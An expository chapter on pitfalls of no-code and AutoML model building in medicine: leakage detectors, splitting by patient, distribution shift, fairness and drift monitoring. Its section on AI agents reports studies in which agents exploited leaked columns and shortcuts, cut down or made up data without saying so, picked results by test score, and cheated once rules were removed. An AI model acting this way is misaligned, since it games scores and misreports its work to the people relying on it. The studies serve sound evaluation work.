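Several AutoML products include leakage detectors, which mostly look for illegitimate inputs. Vendors call this fault target leakage, where the target is the answer the model should predict. The usual detector measures how well a single column of the table predicts the target on its own. A column that predicts the target almost perfectly is suspicious, because legitimate predictors are rarely that good.

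Many detectors report the result as an AUC (area under the curve). For a yes-or-no question, this is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a model that perfectly separates the "yes" cases from the "no" cases has an AUC of 1. A detector that takes blank cells into account would give the survival column in the stroke exercise an AUC of 1.

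Products warn about possible leakage at different thresholds. According to H2O.ai's documentation, *Data leakage and shift detection in Driverless AI*, the software builds a simple model on each column that an initial model found important. By default, it notifies the user if a column's model scores 0.8 or higher and drops the column if the score is above 0.999. DataRobot's *Data quality checks* describes a yellow warning when a related measure, the normalised Gini score, is above 0.85. For a yes-or-no target, this score is twice the AUC minus one, so the warning level corresponds to an AUC of about 0.93. Above a Gini score of 0.975, DataRobot by default leaves the column out of automatic training, unless the user has chosen the list of columns. AWS also scores columns one at a time, on a sample of up to about 1,000 rows, and says that a score of 1 often indicates leakage.

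Dataiku's *ML Diagnostics* describes two checks on the finished model. One warns the user if the model's AUC is above 98%, and the other if a single column accounts for more than 80% of the total importance of the model's inputs.

Other vendors leave more to the user. Microsoft lists preventing target leakage among the practices that users of Azure's Automated ML should apply themselves, not among the software's default protections. It calls leakage "an easy mistake to miss" and suggests being wary of abnormally high accuracy. Google Cloud likewise tells users of its AutoML for tabular data how to avoid leakage when they prepare their data.

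Scoring columns one at a time can miss a leak that depends on a combination of columns. For example, a customer's last payment date and contract end date might each reveal little about whether the customer left, while the gap between them makes it clear. A high score also doesn't prove that a column is illegitimate, since some legitimate measurements predict very well. Only someone who knows when and how each value was recorded can decide. DataRobot's *Target Leakage* says that no method identifies leaks with complete accuracy.

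### Why the detectors miss shared patients

A detector of this kind would probably have missed the leak in the even and odd case numbers. If someone turned the 500 images into a table, with one row per image and columns for stain colour, cell density and similar measurements, no single column would predict an even case number well, because dark stains and dense tumours occur in both groups. The label leaks between rows, because several measurements together identify a patient, and the patient's other rows supply the label.

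If the table also had a case number column, the detector might flag it, since every row with the same number has the same label. Dropping the column would not fix the problem, because the measurements would still identify the patient. The user would see that a leak had been found and removed, but the test score would still be too high.

Alarms triggered by suspiciously good results also fail here. Dataiku's 98% limit would very likely have missed the even-and-odd models, which got about a fifth of their test images wrong. The same limit might well have flagged Google's valid model for glioma and metastasis. H2O's software has a separate check that trains a model to tell training rows from test rows and reports a shift if it succeeds. When the same patients are in both sets, the rows look alike, so this check would not raise an alarm either.

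Some checks do compare examples with one another. AWS warns about duplicate rows, which can undermine a test that depends on independent training and validation data. In another of Jungo and Hewer's controls, both classes contained the same 100 images, with one set turned upside down. Google's service detected the rotated copies, so the researchers couldn't run the experiment there. Microsoft's accepted them and scored 57.5%. But a search for copies is unlikely to match images of two areas of one patient's tumour, because the images are different.

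A preview feature described in Google Cloud's *Evaluate and iterate AutoML image classification models* comes closer. For each evaluated image, it shows a distance that measures how similar the image is to training images. Very small distances throughout a test set could lead an alert user to ask whether the same patients were in both sets, but they could also mean that the images are all alike, as retinal images tend to be. Tracing a suspicious image to its patient may also be hard, because both platforms showed misclassified images without their file names when Jungo and Hewer reviewed them.

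General advice about data doesn't cover leakage either. Microsoft's *How to improve your Custom Vision model* warns that a model trained on apples held in hands and citrus fruit on white plates may learn to tell hands from plates, and it recommends more varied images. This can work, as Jungo and Hewer found when a few pictures of small pieces of liver corrected a model that seemed to tell lung from liver by how much of the picture the tissue filled. But more varied pictures of the same patients would still leave those patients in both the training and test sets.

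### Splitting by patient

The remedy is to assign patients, rather than images, to the training, validation and test sets. All ten images from case 1018 then go to the same set. If that is the test set, the model was not trained on any of that patient's images, so learning to recognise patients no longer raises its score. The expected score on meaningless labels falls to about 50%, and the score on real labels estimates how well the model will do on new patients from the same source.

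This can be done without code on platforms that let users choose the split. For images, Google Cloud has a drop-down menu that lets a user assign a whole upload file to one part of the split, so she can list the test patients' images in a separate file. She must then select the manual split when she starts training, because the split labels alone don't override the default. Images without a split label are left out of the process.

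For tables, Google Cloud's *Data splits for tabular data* describes adding a column that assigns each row to training, validation or testing. The user can also mark only the test rows and let the software divide the rest. This keeps the final test clean if she marks every row from each test patient, but the software may still divide other patients' rows between training and validation. It could then choose a design because that design is good at recognising patients. She can avoid this by filling in the column for every row and keeping each patient's rows in the same set.

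Microsoft's introductory guide to Custom Vision describes no setting for the split, and training uses all the images in the project. The user therefore has to keep all images of some patients out of the project and test the model on them after training, as Jungo and Hewer did. Microsoft suggests testing with additional data, but a user who tests with more pictures of the same patients will get another inflated score.

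*Clinician-Led Code-Free Deep Learning for Detecting Papilledema and Pseudopapilledema* describes a study in which clinicians chose platforms that allow a split by patient. They had 813 images from 289 patients, some taken at different stages of illness, and put 80% of the patients in training and 20% in testing. They didn't train a comparison model on a random split, so their study can't show how much leakage they avoided.

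When data is split by patient, the test set has fewer independent cases than its number of images suggests. With Jungo and Hewer's 51 cases, a 10% test set would contain five patients, and one unusual tumour could move the score by 20 points. Cross-validation by patient makes better use of so few cases because each patient is in the test set once. A builder with only a handful of patients has too little data for a reliable estimate, however many photographs she has of each.

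Splitting the data by patient isn't always right. Google Cloud gives the example of sales data from several shops, where the user should keep each shop's records in one set if the model will mainly make predictions for other shops. Kapoor and Narayanan allow related examples in both the training and test sets when the model will be used on examples related in the same way to its training data. A clinic that wants to follow its existing patients could reasonably test a model on new images of patients in the training set, preferably taken after the training images. A no-code tool can't determine the right split from the file, but before training it could prompt the user to specify whether several examples come from the same person or place, and whether the model will have to work on new people or places.

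## Distribution shift: a fracture classifier put online without code

Even a clean split by patient can't show how well a model will perform at another site, and no-code tools make it easy to deploy one there. In *Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs*, Bachir, Nawathey and colleagues (2026) went from a public dataset to a working online service without writing any code.

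The team, based mostly at medical schools in California, used Google's Vertex AI AutoML to sort X-ray images of bones into fractured and not fractured. The 420 images came from two hospital laboratories, and 130 showed fractures. The copy the team downloaded was already split into 336 images for training, 42 for validation and 42 for testing. The files don't identify patients, so the same person may appear in both training and testing. Training took less than two hours. The team then deployed the model to an endpoint, an online address that accepts an image and returns a prediction.

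### Ten fractures out of thirteen

The platform reported an overall precision and recall of 90.5%. Both equal the share of images the model labelled correctly, because it gives every image exactly one of two labels. The model labelled 97% of the normal images correctly, but only 77% of the fractures.

The output that the team kept contained percentages but no counts, and Bachir and colleagues chose not to work backwards from rounded figures. The following counts are therefore a reconstruction, not a published result:

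| | Fractured | Not fractured |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "fractured" | 10 | 1 |
| Model answers "not fractured" | 3 | 28 |

Ten out of 13 is 77%, 28 out of 29 is 97%, and 38 out of 42 is 90.5%. No other whole numbers fit all three percentages in a test set of 42 images.

Thirteen fractures are too few to estimate the model's sensitivity precisely. The 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 13 (Wilson's method) runs from about 50% to 92%, so the model might miss anywhere from one in twelve fractures to half of them. The uncertainty is greater if several of the 13 images came from one patient.

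The default threshold of 0.5, which the team didn't adjust for clinical use, may explain some of the misses. The model's average precision for fractures (the area under the precision-recall curve) was 0.972 out of 1. This suggests that it gave most fractured images higher scores than most normal ones, and that a lower threshold might have caught more fractures with a few extra false alarms.

Once the model was online, the team sent it two fracture images and two normal ones. It labelled all four correctly, with confidence between 94.8% and 98.8%. This is weak evidence that the model is accurate, though a builder could easily find it reassuring. A model with the error rates above would label two random fractures and two random normal images correctly about 55% of the time, and the team had picked these four as examples.

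Bachir and colleagues acknowledge nearly all of this themselves. They used the four images only to show that the endpoint worked, and removed it afterwards. They make no claim of clinical benefit, list nine groups of limitations, and say that a model that misses about one fracture in four is unsuitable for independent diagnosis. They also knew what to look for, whereas someone who looked only at the 90.5% figure could have deployed the same model and left it running.

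### When fractures become rarer

Fractures made up 31% of the test images. Suppose a clinic X-rays many people with minor injuries, and only 5% of its images show a fracture. If the model makes errors at the same rates as in the reconstruction, the results look like this:

| | Test images | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Images that show a fracture | 31% | 5% |
| Alarms that are right | 91% | 54% |
| Images labelled correctly | 90.5% | 95.6% |
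| Images labelled correctly by calling everything normal | 69% | 95% |

Nearly half of the alarms at the clinic are false, for the same reason that precision fell when the eye doctor lent her model to a screening service. The fracture model's accuracy has gone up because the clinic has more normal images, which the model classifies more accurately, so a manager who watched only accuracy would think the model had improved.

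The 54% is fragile because it depends on a single false alarm among 29 normal images. Two false alarms would have made it 37%, and none would have made it 100%.

A larger test set makes such estimates more precise but doesn't remove the problem. *Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs*, by the same lead author and most of the same team, tested a model on 954 images from a dataset with equal numbers of each class. The model recognised 91% of the glaucoma images and 94% of the others, so its overall accuracy of 92.5% was close to its accuracy on each class. But in any screening service, fewer than half of the patients have glaucoma. If 5% had it, only about 44% of the patients the model flagged would have the disease.

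### What can change between training and use

The clinic example changes only one aspect of the case mix and assumes that the model still catches 77% of fractures. That may be optimistic, because a clinic with few fractures may see a larger share of hairline cracks, which are harder to spot.

A new site or new equipment changes the images. Bachir and colleagues warn that their images with fractures may have differed from the normal ones in body part, positioning, cropping or borders, and that the model may have learned those differences instead of what a fracture looks like. For instance, if training images with fractures tended to have a dark border, the model could fail at a hospital whose machine puts one on every image.

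The relation between inputs and outcome can also change while the inputs stay the same. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* gives the example of a model that predicts how much a customer will spend. As customers' habits change, so do the factors that predict their spending. Similarly, if a hospital decided to count old, healed fractures as fractures, some of the classifier's previously correct answers would become wrong.

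These changes call for different remedies. If only the frequency of fractures has changed, a new threshold may be enough. A new machine may require training images from that machine, and a new definition of a fracture requires new labels.

### Code-free models on outside data

Few studies have measured how code-free models perform on data from elsewhere. One is *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021), in which clinicians used Google's service to train a model on 173,819 retinal photographs from UK Biobank, a large research study of mostly healthy volunteers. The model predicts a person's sex, which has no clinical use. The clinicians chose the task because eye specialists can't tell a person's sex by looking at a retina, so it would test whether the software could find patterns unknown to them.

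The model was right 86.5% of the time on later UK Biobank photographs, but 78.6% of the time on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The clinicians had not put any UK Biobank participant's photographs in both the training and test data, so shared patients probably don't explain the higher accuracy on UK Biobank photographs.

Moorfields used a different camera model from UK Biobank, and its patients were older and had much more eye disease. Korot and colleagues separated the 144 photographs with a healthy fovea (the centre of the retina) from the 108 with disease there. Accuracy was 85.4% for the healthy group, close to the internal result, and 69.4% for the diseased group. This suggests that the case mix was the main cause of the drop. The camera may still have lowered accuracy by a few points, since 144 photographs are too few to rule that out.

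The clinicians had also removed poor-quality photographs, about a third of each test collection. A clinic would have to screen out such images itself or use the model on them. The model's accuracy on the discarded UK Biobank photographs was 77.0%. Including them would have lowered accuracy on the internal test from 86.5% to about 83%.

Plant pathologists found larger drops. For Choudhary, Sentil and colleagues (2023), in *Non-coding deep learning models for tomato biotic and abiotic stress classification*, one person photographed diseased tomato plants in Florida and Georgia with one Android phone and a magnifying lens. The researchers trained models on several no-code platforms and tested three of them on 200 leaf photographs that someone else had taken with an iPhone. The F1 scores, out of 100, fell on all three:

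| Platform | Original test | Outside photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Google Teachable Machine | 91.7 | 76.3 |
| Google AutoML Vision | 96.1 | 86.6 |
| Microsoft Custom Vision | 98.2 | 88.3 |

Each photograph gets one label, so these scores are in effect the percentage of photographs labelled correctly. Custom Vision's error rate rose from about 2% to 12%, but it was still the best of the three.

Choudhary and colleagues report a milder figure in their abstract, a drop in accuracy of no more than 7%. They score each photograph as a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each possible label. With six labels, a model that picks the wrong one gets two answers wrong and four right. The published rates are consistent with an outside test that had six labels. If so, a model that mislabels 24% of the photographs still has an accuracy of 92%. The 24% is the more relevant figure for a farmer who needs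 to know which disease to treat.

The F1 scores don't support the researchers' view that the small drop in accuracy was a sign that the models had neither overfitted nor benefited from data leakage. When a symptom was too big for one picture, the photographer took several, so a random split could have put pictures of the same leaf in both training and testing. Some of the gap may therefore come from inflated original scores rather than the new phone.

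The model that training starts from can matter as much as the data. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* (2026), which did not test no-code tools, covers classifiers of diabetic eye disease built on three existing image models. When the researchers tested the classifiers on another public dataset, their AUCs fell by 0.07, 0.24 and 0.29. Someone who writes code can choose the model with the smallest drop, but Bachir and colleagues could not choose which model to start from.

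### What clinical studies report

*Clinical performance of automated machine learning* (Thirunavukarasu, Elangovan and colleagues, 2024) reviews 82 clinical AutoML studies that had appeared by July 2022. Many of them used coding libraries, so the review covers medical researchers in general more than people who can't program.

The median study met 14 of the 27 items on a checklist for early clinical trials of decision-support software, a harsh standard for work that mostly reused old data and never reached a patient. Other results are harder to excuse. Only 21 of the 79 studies that gave at least one of three common performance measures included 95% confidence intervals. Twenty-eight studies concluded that AutoML was better than conventional methods, but the reported numbers supported that conclusion in only 11.

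The review calls external validation critical and warns that scores may be inflated without it. It partly blames the software, because many platforms can't test a batch of new images or export the model for testing elsewhere. Choudhary and colleagues found that Teachable Machine and Custom Vision accepted outside images only one at a time. Clarifai and Amazon's Rekognition Custom Labels required users to deploy the model before testing it on outside images, although this safety check should come before deployment.

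The fracture study appeared four years after the review's cut-off. It reports its work more openly than most of those 82 studies, but it also lacks confidence intervals and a test on outside data.

### Errors that an overall score hides

An overall score is an average, so common cases count most. Fewer than a third of the fracture model's test images showed fractures, so its weakness on them barely lowered its overall score. Musigmann, Akkurt and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the applicability and performance of Auto ML for potential applications*, found the same pattern when they predicted whether surgeons could remove a brain tumour completely. Their AutoML model, built in code, was 82% accurate, while always predicting complete removal would have been about 78% accurate. The model identified only 58% of the patients whose tumours surgeons could only partly remove.

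A weakness can also appear only on outside data. *Research on the construction of an AI diagnostic model for plus disease* (2026) describes a conventionally built model for an eye disease of premature babies. The model recognised 86% of intermediate cases in the original test but 56% on an outside dataset, where it still identified 93% of normal eyes and all severe cases. The overall AUC of 0.83 does not show which babies the model would misjudge.

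Platforms usually report results for each label, so a careful user can find weaknesses of this sort, but platforms can't report results for a group that the data doesn't record. The retinal model's accuracy of 78.6% at Moorfields combined 85.4% for one group of photographs and 69.4% for another. The clinicians discovered this only because they had marked which photographs showed foveal disease. The fracture images had no record of age, sex or body part, so nobody could check whether all three missed fractures were in wrists, or in children.

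### What fairness-aware AutoML can automate

Uneven errors become a question of fairness when the neglected group is defined by sex, race, age or disability. Researchers have built AutoML systems that let the user specify a sensitive characteristic and a measure of fairness, then search for models that score well on both accuracy and fairness.

*Can Fairness be Automated?* (Weerts, Pfisterer et al., 2023) explains the two best-known measures of fairness. Demographic parity requires the model to select the same share of each group. Equalized odds requires it to have the same recall and false-alarm rate in each group. Suppose 30% of older patients' X-rays show a fracture but only 10% of younger patients' do. A perfect model would satisfy equalized odds but violate demographic parity, because it would flag three times as large a share of the older patients' images. Equalized odds is clearly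 the better choice for fractures, but the choice is much harder for job applications, since past discrimination may have shaped the records that define a "good" candidate.

Once someone has chosen a measure, software can do the rest of the search well. It trains many candidate models and records each one's accuracy and the gap between groups. It can pick the most accurate model whose gap stays below a set limit, or show the user every model that no other candidate beats on both counts. Weerts and colleagues prefer the second approach because people rarely know the right limit in advance. They cite experiments in which tuning ordinary algorithms worked as well as or better than using special fairness algorithms. A tool could also warn users when a group is very small or when outcomes differ sharply between groups.

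The software can't determine which groups matter or whether the labels measure the right thing. Weerts and colleagues give the example of arrest records, which reflect where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes. A model can treat groups equally as measured by arrest records and still reproduce the bias in those records. The software also can't evaluate the project itself. A city could use the same welfare data to look for fraud or to find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied.

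A model can meet even a sensible measure, such as equal false alarm rates, by raising false alarms for the group that had fewer, which helps nobody. Small groups also make the results unreliable. If the 13 test fractures came from seven women and six men, one more miss would lower a group's recall by 14 to 17 percentage points, and the search would choose between models largely by luck.

Weerts and colleagues, some of whom develop AutoML systems, conclude that fairness can't be automated but that these tools can still help people who work on it. They also worry that users will trust a model more because the tool was supposed to handle fairness. The concern is reasonable, but they don't test it with no-code users. The problem was more basic in the clinical studies published by mid-2022. The 2024 review found no consideration of ethics, including fairness, in any of the 82.

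### What a drift monitor compares

After deployment, a drift monitor can alert users when incoming data no longer resembles the training data. Google Cloud's monitor compares recent data with a baseline, which is either the training data or data from an earlier period of use. For a column of categories, such as customer type, it calculates the share of records in each category. For a column of numbers, it divides the range into equal intervals and calculates the share in each. It then computes a distance between the baseline shares and the recent shares, and alerts the user if the distance exceeds a threshold, 0.3 by default.

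L-infinity, one of the distances for categories, is the largest change in any category's share. If one type of customer goes from 20% of records to 55%, the distance is 0.35 and the monitor raises an alert.

According to Google Cloud's *Set up model monitoring*, the monitor can also track how often an AutoML model that classifies rows of a table gives each label. Suppose such a model had the same error rates as the fracture classifier and moved to the clinic where 5% of cases are fractures. Its share of "fractured" answers would fall from 26% to 7%, a distance of 0.19. A user who kept the threshold at 0.3 would get no alert, although nearly half of the "fractured" answers would now be wrong.

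The fracture model would have had no such monitor, because Google describes the service as one for tabular models. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* gives the same restriction for another check, which tracks how much each input contributes to the predictions. That check also relies on Vertex Explainable AI, which Google is retiring.

Even with better coverage and a lower threshold, no monitor of this kind could detect every drop in accuracy, because measuring accuracy requires the true answers and the monitor has only the inputs and the model's own answers. If two hospitals sent a model identical images but only one counted healed fractures as fractures, the model would give both the same answers and the monitor would calculate the same distances, yet the model would be less accurate at one of them. The monitor can also miss Google's own example of changing customer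 habits. If customers of the same age with the same purchase history start to spend less, the inputs don't change.

An alert doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen, either, because the hospital might be seeing more patients of a kind that the model handles well. One can estimate the new accuracy by assuming that only the case mix has changed, as in the clinic table, but checking that assumption requires new labels.

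Labeling new images takes time, and the quickest way to do it is misleading. If radiologists re-examine only the images that the model flags, they learn how many alarms are false but not how many fractures it missed. To estimate that, they would have to check a random sample of all images. At the clinic where 5% of images show fractures, they would need to check about 2,000 images to find 100 fractures. If the model had caught 77 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would still run from about 68% to 84%.

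## AI agents that build the model on request

The fracture classifier came from a service whose maker had fixed most of the training procedure in advance. An AI coding agent instead writes or adapts the procedure for each request. Users still write no code, but more decisions are hidden from them, and those decisions can differ from one request to the next.

### What the user approves

When a user asks an agent to fine-tune a model with Hugging Face's tools, the plan the user must approve mainly covers the machine, time and cost. After approval, a web page plots the loss during training, and the company's tutorial describes a steadily falling loss as the sign of a healthy run. If training runs out of memory, the agent suggests smaller batches or a bigger machine. The finished model goes straight to the user's account on Hugging Face's site.

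The plan leaves out how many times training will go through the data, how large each adjustment to the parameters will be, and whether any examples will be held back for testing. A user can ask for specific settings, and one sample request specifies three passes and a saved copy every 500 steps. Someone who doesn't know these settings exist will accept whatever the agent picks. The plan does mention the upload, but two readers still asked in the comments whether the finished model would be public or private.

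### Four faults in automated research

Hidden choices of this kind can spoil a result without appearing in the final report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four such faults. Both systems plan experiments, run them and write a paper about the results. They are tools for researchers, but using them resembles making a no-code request, because the user states a goal and gets back a finished report with a score.

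Luo and colleagues invented a new task, because the answers to a public one might already be in a language model's training data. They used strings of coloured shapes that a hidden rule accepts or rejects, such as a rule requiring exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. Since they made the data themselves, they knew how hard each dataset was and what score a model could reach without cheating.

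The researchers first tested how each system chose benchmarks, the datasets used to measure a method's performance. Each system had to pick four from a list of 20. The researchers randomised the names and order, and showed the best previous score beside each dataset. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 tended to choose easy datasets. The easiest of five difficulty levels made up 47% of its choices, compared with 18% when the researchers hid the previous scores.

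To test for leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only 80% or 70%, so a higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test labels. They found no run in which either system had done this. The test could have missed milder leaks, because nine of Agent Laboratory's 20 models scored below 60% and could have gained a lot from a leak without exceeding the 80% or 70% limit.

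The test did expose a different fault, which was that both systems sometimes changed the data. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five of its 20 runs, scoring 100% in three of them, after using only part of the data or making up its own. Agent Laboratory cut down or replaced the data in two runs and didn't mention this in its papers.

To test how the two systems choose measures, Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable versions of accuracy and arranged the test data so that one came out lower. Neither system tended to report the higher one. Agent Laboratory's choice followed the order in which the instructions listed the measures. When one particular measure was listed first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including those where it was the lower of the two. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither requested measure in 16 of 40 runs, and instead used others such as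 the F1 score or the training loss.

The strongest evidence of a fault concerned selection after the fact. Both systems run several experiments and then decide which one to develop or report. The researchers took 20 projects, each with five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores and left everything else alone. A system that ignored test scores when choosing would have chosen as before. The table shows how often each system picked the experiments with the best and worst validation scores, over 200 trials:

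| | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory picks the best | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory picks the worst | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 picks the best | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 picks the worst | 0% | 49% |

This fault does more harm when the test set is small. If five models are all truly 80% accurate and the test set has 100 examples, each score has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the errors are also independent, the best of the five scores will average about 84.7%. With the 10,000 test examples that Luo and colleagues used, it would average about 80.5%. With only 42 test images, as in the fracture study, the fault could inflate the best score much more.

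### Auditing the paper or the whole record

Luo and colleagues also measured how well an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of them faulty. The model's accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. For leakage alone, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%.

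The comparison probably overstates somewhat how much the logs and code help. Leakage was rare in the original projects, so the researchers added it by editing the code and logs, and the papers, written before those edits, could not show any sign of it. The judge with access to the logs and code also flagged 30% of the sound projects. If only one project in ten were faulty, more than three quarters of that judge's warnings would be false alarms.

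A no-code user who reads only the agent's closing summary is in much the same position as the judge who saw only the paper. The summary may even describe work the agent never did. *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (2026) lists faults that a final score can't reveal, including agents reporting improvements without having run anything.

### Agents tested in 2026

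The systems in that study ran on 2025 models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Some newer models still use leaked information when the instructions don't rule it out. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build a model that predicts which hospital patients will die. The synthetic data included columns for things nobody knows at admission, such as the length of the stay. When the instructions asked only for the highest AUC, GPT-6-astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash used such columns in all 10 of their runs. When the instructions added that the model must predict at admission and use no later information, neither did so in any of 10 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the columns under both instructions, in a smaller test through a chat window.

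Finding no leakage in ten runs is compatible with a true leakage rate of up to 31%. The instruction also worked less well a month earlier with older models. Despite it, GPT-4o leaked in four of ten runs and DeepSeek V3 in nine. The raw records of those earlier runs no longer exist.

An ordinary search program without a language model picked the same columns, so the choice comes from aiming for a high score, and AutoML can make it too. The resulting scores don't look suspicious, because no model in the main comparison had an AUC above 0.86, far below the 0.98 at which Dataiku's software warns users. A clinician would know that the length of a stay is unknown at admission, but she would also have to realise that she needs to tell the agent when the prediction takes place.

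Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven agents three kinds of synthetic table with planted shortcuts. One kind reproduces the fault of shared patients. Every row belongs to an "entity", such as a user or a device, and the same entities appear in the training and test data. Part of the answer depends on the other columns, and part is a fixed amount for each entity. An agent can therefore do well on this test data by looking up each entity's average in the training data, but this fails on a hidden test set with new entities.

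Language models judging the runs found that 57% of the submitted solutions exploited a shortcut, including 82.5% of those on the entity task. The overall rate was 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, 50% for GPT-5.4 and 21% for Kimi K2.5, but more than half of Kimi K2.5's runs recorded no experiments.

Prasad and colleagues call this cheating, which is too harsh for some of the runs. The basic instructions asked for the lowest error and didn't mention new entities, and a lookup is a sound method for a shop that wants predictions about its existing customers. But when a second version of the instructions warned against overlapping entities and duplicates, the rate fell only from 60% to 54%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62% to 38%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51% to 59%. The warning may have had less effect than the one in LeakBench because it was more general, or because the models were older.

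The logs often contained the warning a user would have needed. In 35% of the runs that both judges flagged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned whether its shortcut was valid but submitted the solution anyway.

In preliminary trials, the same team had Claude fine-tune small Qwen models for a programming test. They took the set-up from *PostTrainBench* (2026), whose rules forbid training on the test questions. Claude did not cheat in any of four runs under those rules. When the team removed the rules against specific cheats, Claude cheated in four of five runs. One of those runs scored 99.4%, while the best run without cheating scored 67.7%. *PostTrainBench* uses a language model to check each run for cheating. A non-expert who asks an agent for the best possible score has no such check unless the tool includes one.

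A good score can hide problems other than leakage, such as poor calibration. In *Auto-MD-bench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) had four agents build models for 15 medical tasks and examined the models' calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives patients a 20% risk of an event, about 20% of them go on to have it. Models from the two best agents, Codex and Autoresearch, beat simple models with fixed settings on the main score, but their average calibration error was about three times as large. Much of the gap came from runs that presented rankings as probabilities, though a ranking shows only which patients are at higher risk, not how high their risk is. Only six of the 168 valid runs checked how well the model did for patients of different ages or sexes.

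### Safeguards that a novice might omit

Agents can also do careful work that a first-time builder would probably skip. In the same tests, Codex and Autoresearch rarely relied on a single split of the data. When Zhou and colleagues added calibration to the stated goal of a task on diabetes patients, the average calibration error fell from 0.172 to 0.016 and the AUC stayed about the same. Without any such request, Codex's calibration error across all the tasks was lower with Gemini 3.8 Flash (0.029) than with Qwen3.8 Flash (0.086).

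The most encouraging example is the prototype in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), in which clinicians use plain language to direct Claude Opus 4.6 to build models. One clinician wanted a model that recognises a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, but warned that it might instead learn to recognise the drain that doctors insert after the diagnosis. The X-rays had no labels for drains, so the agent proposed training a separate drain detector and used its output to weaken the link between drains and the diagnosis. The share of false alarms that came from images with drains dropped from 40% to 19%. On images without drains, the AUC rose in all five test collections, including from 0.701 to 0.898 in the one from Nagoya.

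The clinician had the medical insight, and the agent supplied a remedy that few clinicians could have programmed. But the researchers had written the basic safeguards into the agent's instructions, which required it to split the data by patient wherever the files identified patients and kept the test set out of its reach. The prototype therefore doesn't show what an agent would do for a clinician working alone. Six clinicians tried the prototype, with no comparison group.

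The agent's user guide for the lung model also contains an error that a careful reader could catch. It recommends a threshold that gives few false alarms but finds only about 60% of collapsed lungs, on the grounds that a missed case is more harmful than a false alarm. That reasoning instead supports a threshold that finds more collapsed lungs, even if it gives more false alarms.

Few studies directly compare agents with people. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) compared ChatGPT Codex 5.2 with human experts on a statistical task. The experts' work was consistently good, while Codex often made errors of "a catastrophic magnitude". It wrote a standard weighting method from scratch instead of using existing packages, and repeatedly got it wrong. But a non-expert's alternative to an agent is usually an AutoML service or no model at all, rather than an expert. The study by Yao and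 colleagues is still the closest test of that choice. Its 15 participants did better with plain-language requests, but the data had no faults to find.

### Checking the agent's code for leakage

An agent leaves a script that a colleague or another program can examine, even if the user can't read it. This is an advantage over a closed AutoML service, which returns a model and a score but doesn't let anyone outside the company inspect how it prepared the data.

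Truong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LeakageDetector 2.0*, describe a free extension for a popular code editor that does this by static analysis. It doesn't run the code. It traces where each table of data comes from and which later steps use it, and looks for three patterns:

| Pattern | What the code does | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Trains on a table that still contains test examples | Train only on the training part |
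| Preprocessing | Rescales the data or selects columns before splitting | Split first, then prepare the data using the training part alone |
| Multi-test | Scores several models on the same test data | Test the final model on new data |

The multi-test pattern is close to what Luo and colleagues found in automated research. The extension can rewrite the code for the other two patterns, but for this one it only inserts a placeholder where the user should load a new test set. A user who has no more data can't do that.

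All three patterns are common in code that people write. *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, which introduced the underlying analysis, reported multi-test leakage in 18.5% of public notebooks, preprocessing leakage in 12.3% and overlap in 6.5%. The analysis is 92.9% accurate, according to *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026). Truong and colleagues didn't measure its accuracy again, but they tried their extension on 31 files and with three student volunteers. The extension's repairs also need checking. Their printed example of a repaired preprocessing leak splits a table before creating it and stores the parts in the wrong order, which may be a misprint.

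The warnings differ greatly in importance. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the effects of different types of data leakage across 2,047 datasets. Rescaling the data before splitting it into training and test sets changed the AUC by less than 0.005. Peeking at the test data raised it by 0.040, and keeping the best of several random starts raised it by 0.045. A novice cannot tell from a list of warnings that the one about preprocessing is often the least urgent.

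Developers can also build such checks into the agent. *MLE-STAR* (2025) describes an agent that checks its own script for leakage and corrects it. When this check was switched off in one competition, the agent built inputs from the column the model was supposed to predict, and the model did poorly on the test data. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* proposes software that blocks invalid steps when the code runs. This would suit non-experts better than an extension for programmers, because they wouldn't have to know it exists.

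Checking the code alone can't reveal the leaks that agents chose most often in the 2026 tests. A script can have nothing wrong with its structure and still predict death from the length of a hospital stay, or split rows at random when several belong to one patient. For the first case, Bao and colleagues wrote a program that uses a list of when each column becomes available and rejects any model that uses a column from after the moment of prediction. When they gave the columns innocent names, the program still caught the leak in all 10 runs, while a filter that looked for suspicious names caught it in none. A physician could write the list without knowing any code, but the program relies on the list being correct, so a false entry would defeat it.

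## Harmless fine-tuning data and the loss of refusals

Fine-tuning a language model can make it less safe outside the task it was tuned for, where the builder isn't checking. If the eye doctor fine-tunes a model on her clinic's replies to patients, it may start to answer dangerous requests that the original model would have refused, even though the training data contains nothing harmful.

### The 2023 experiments

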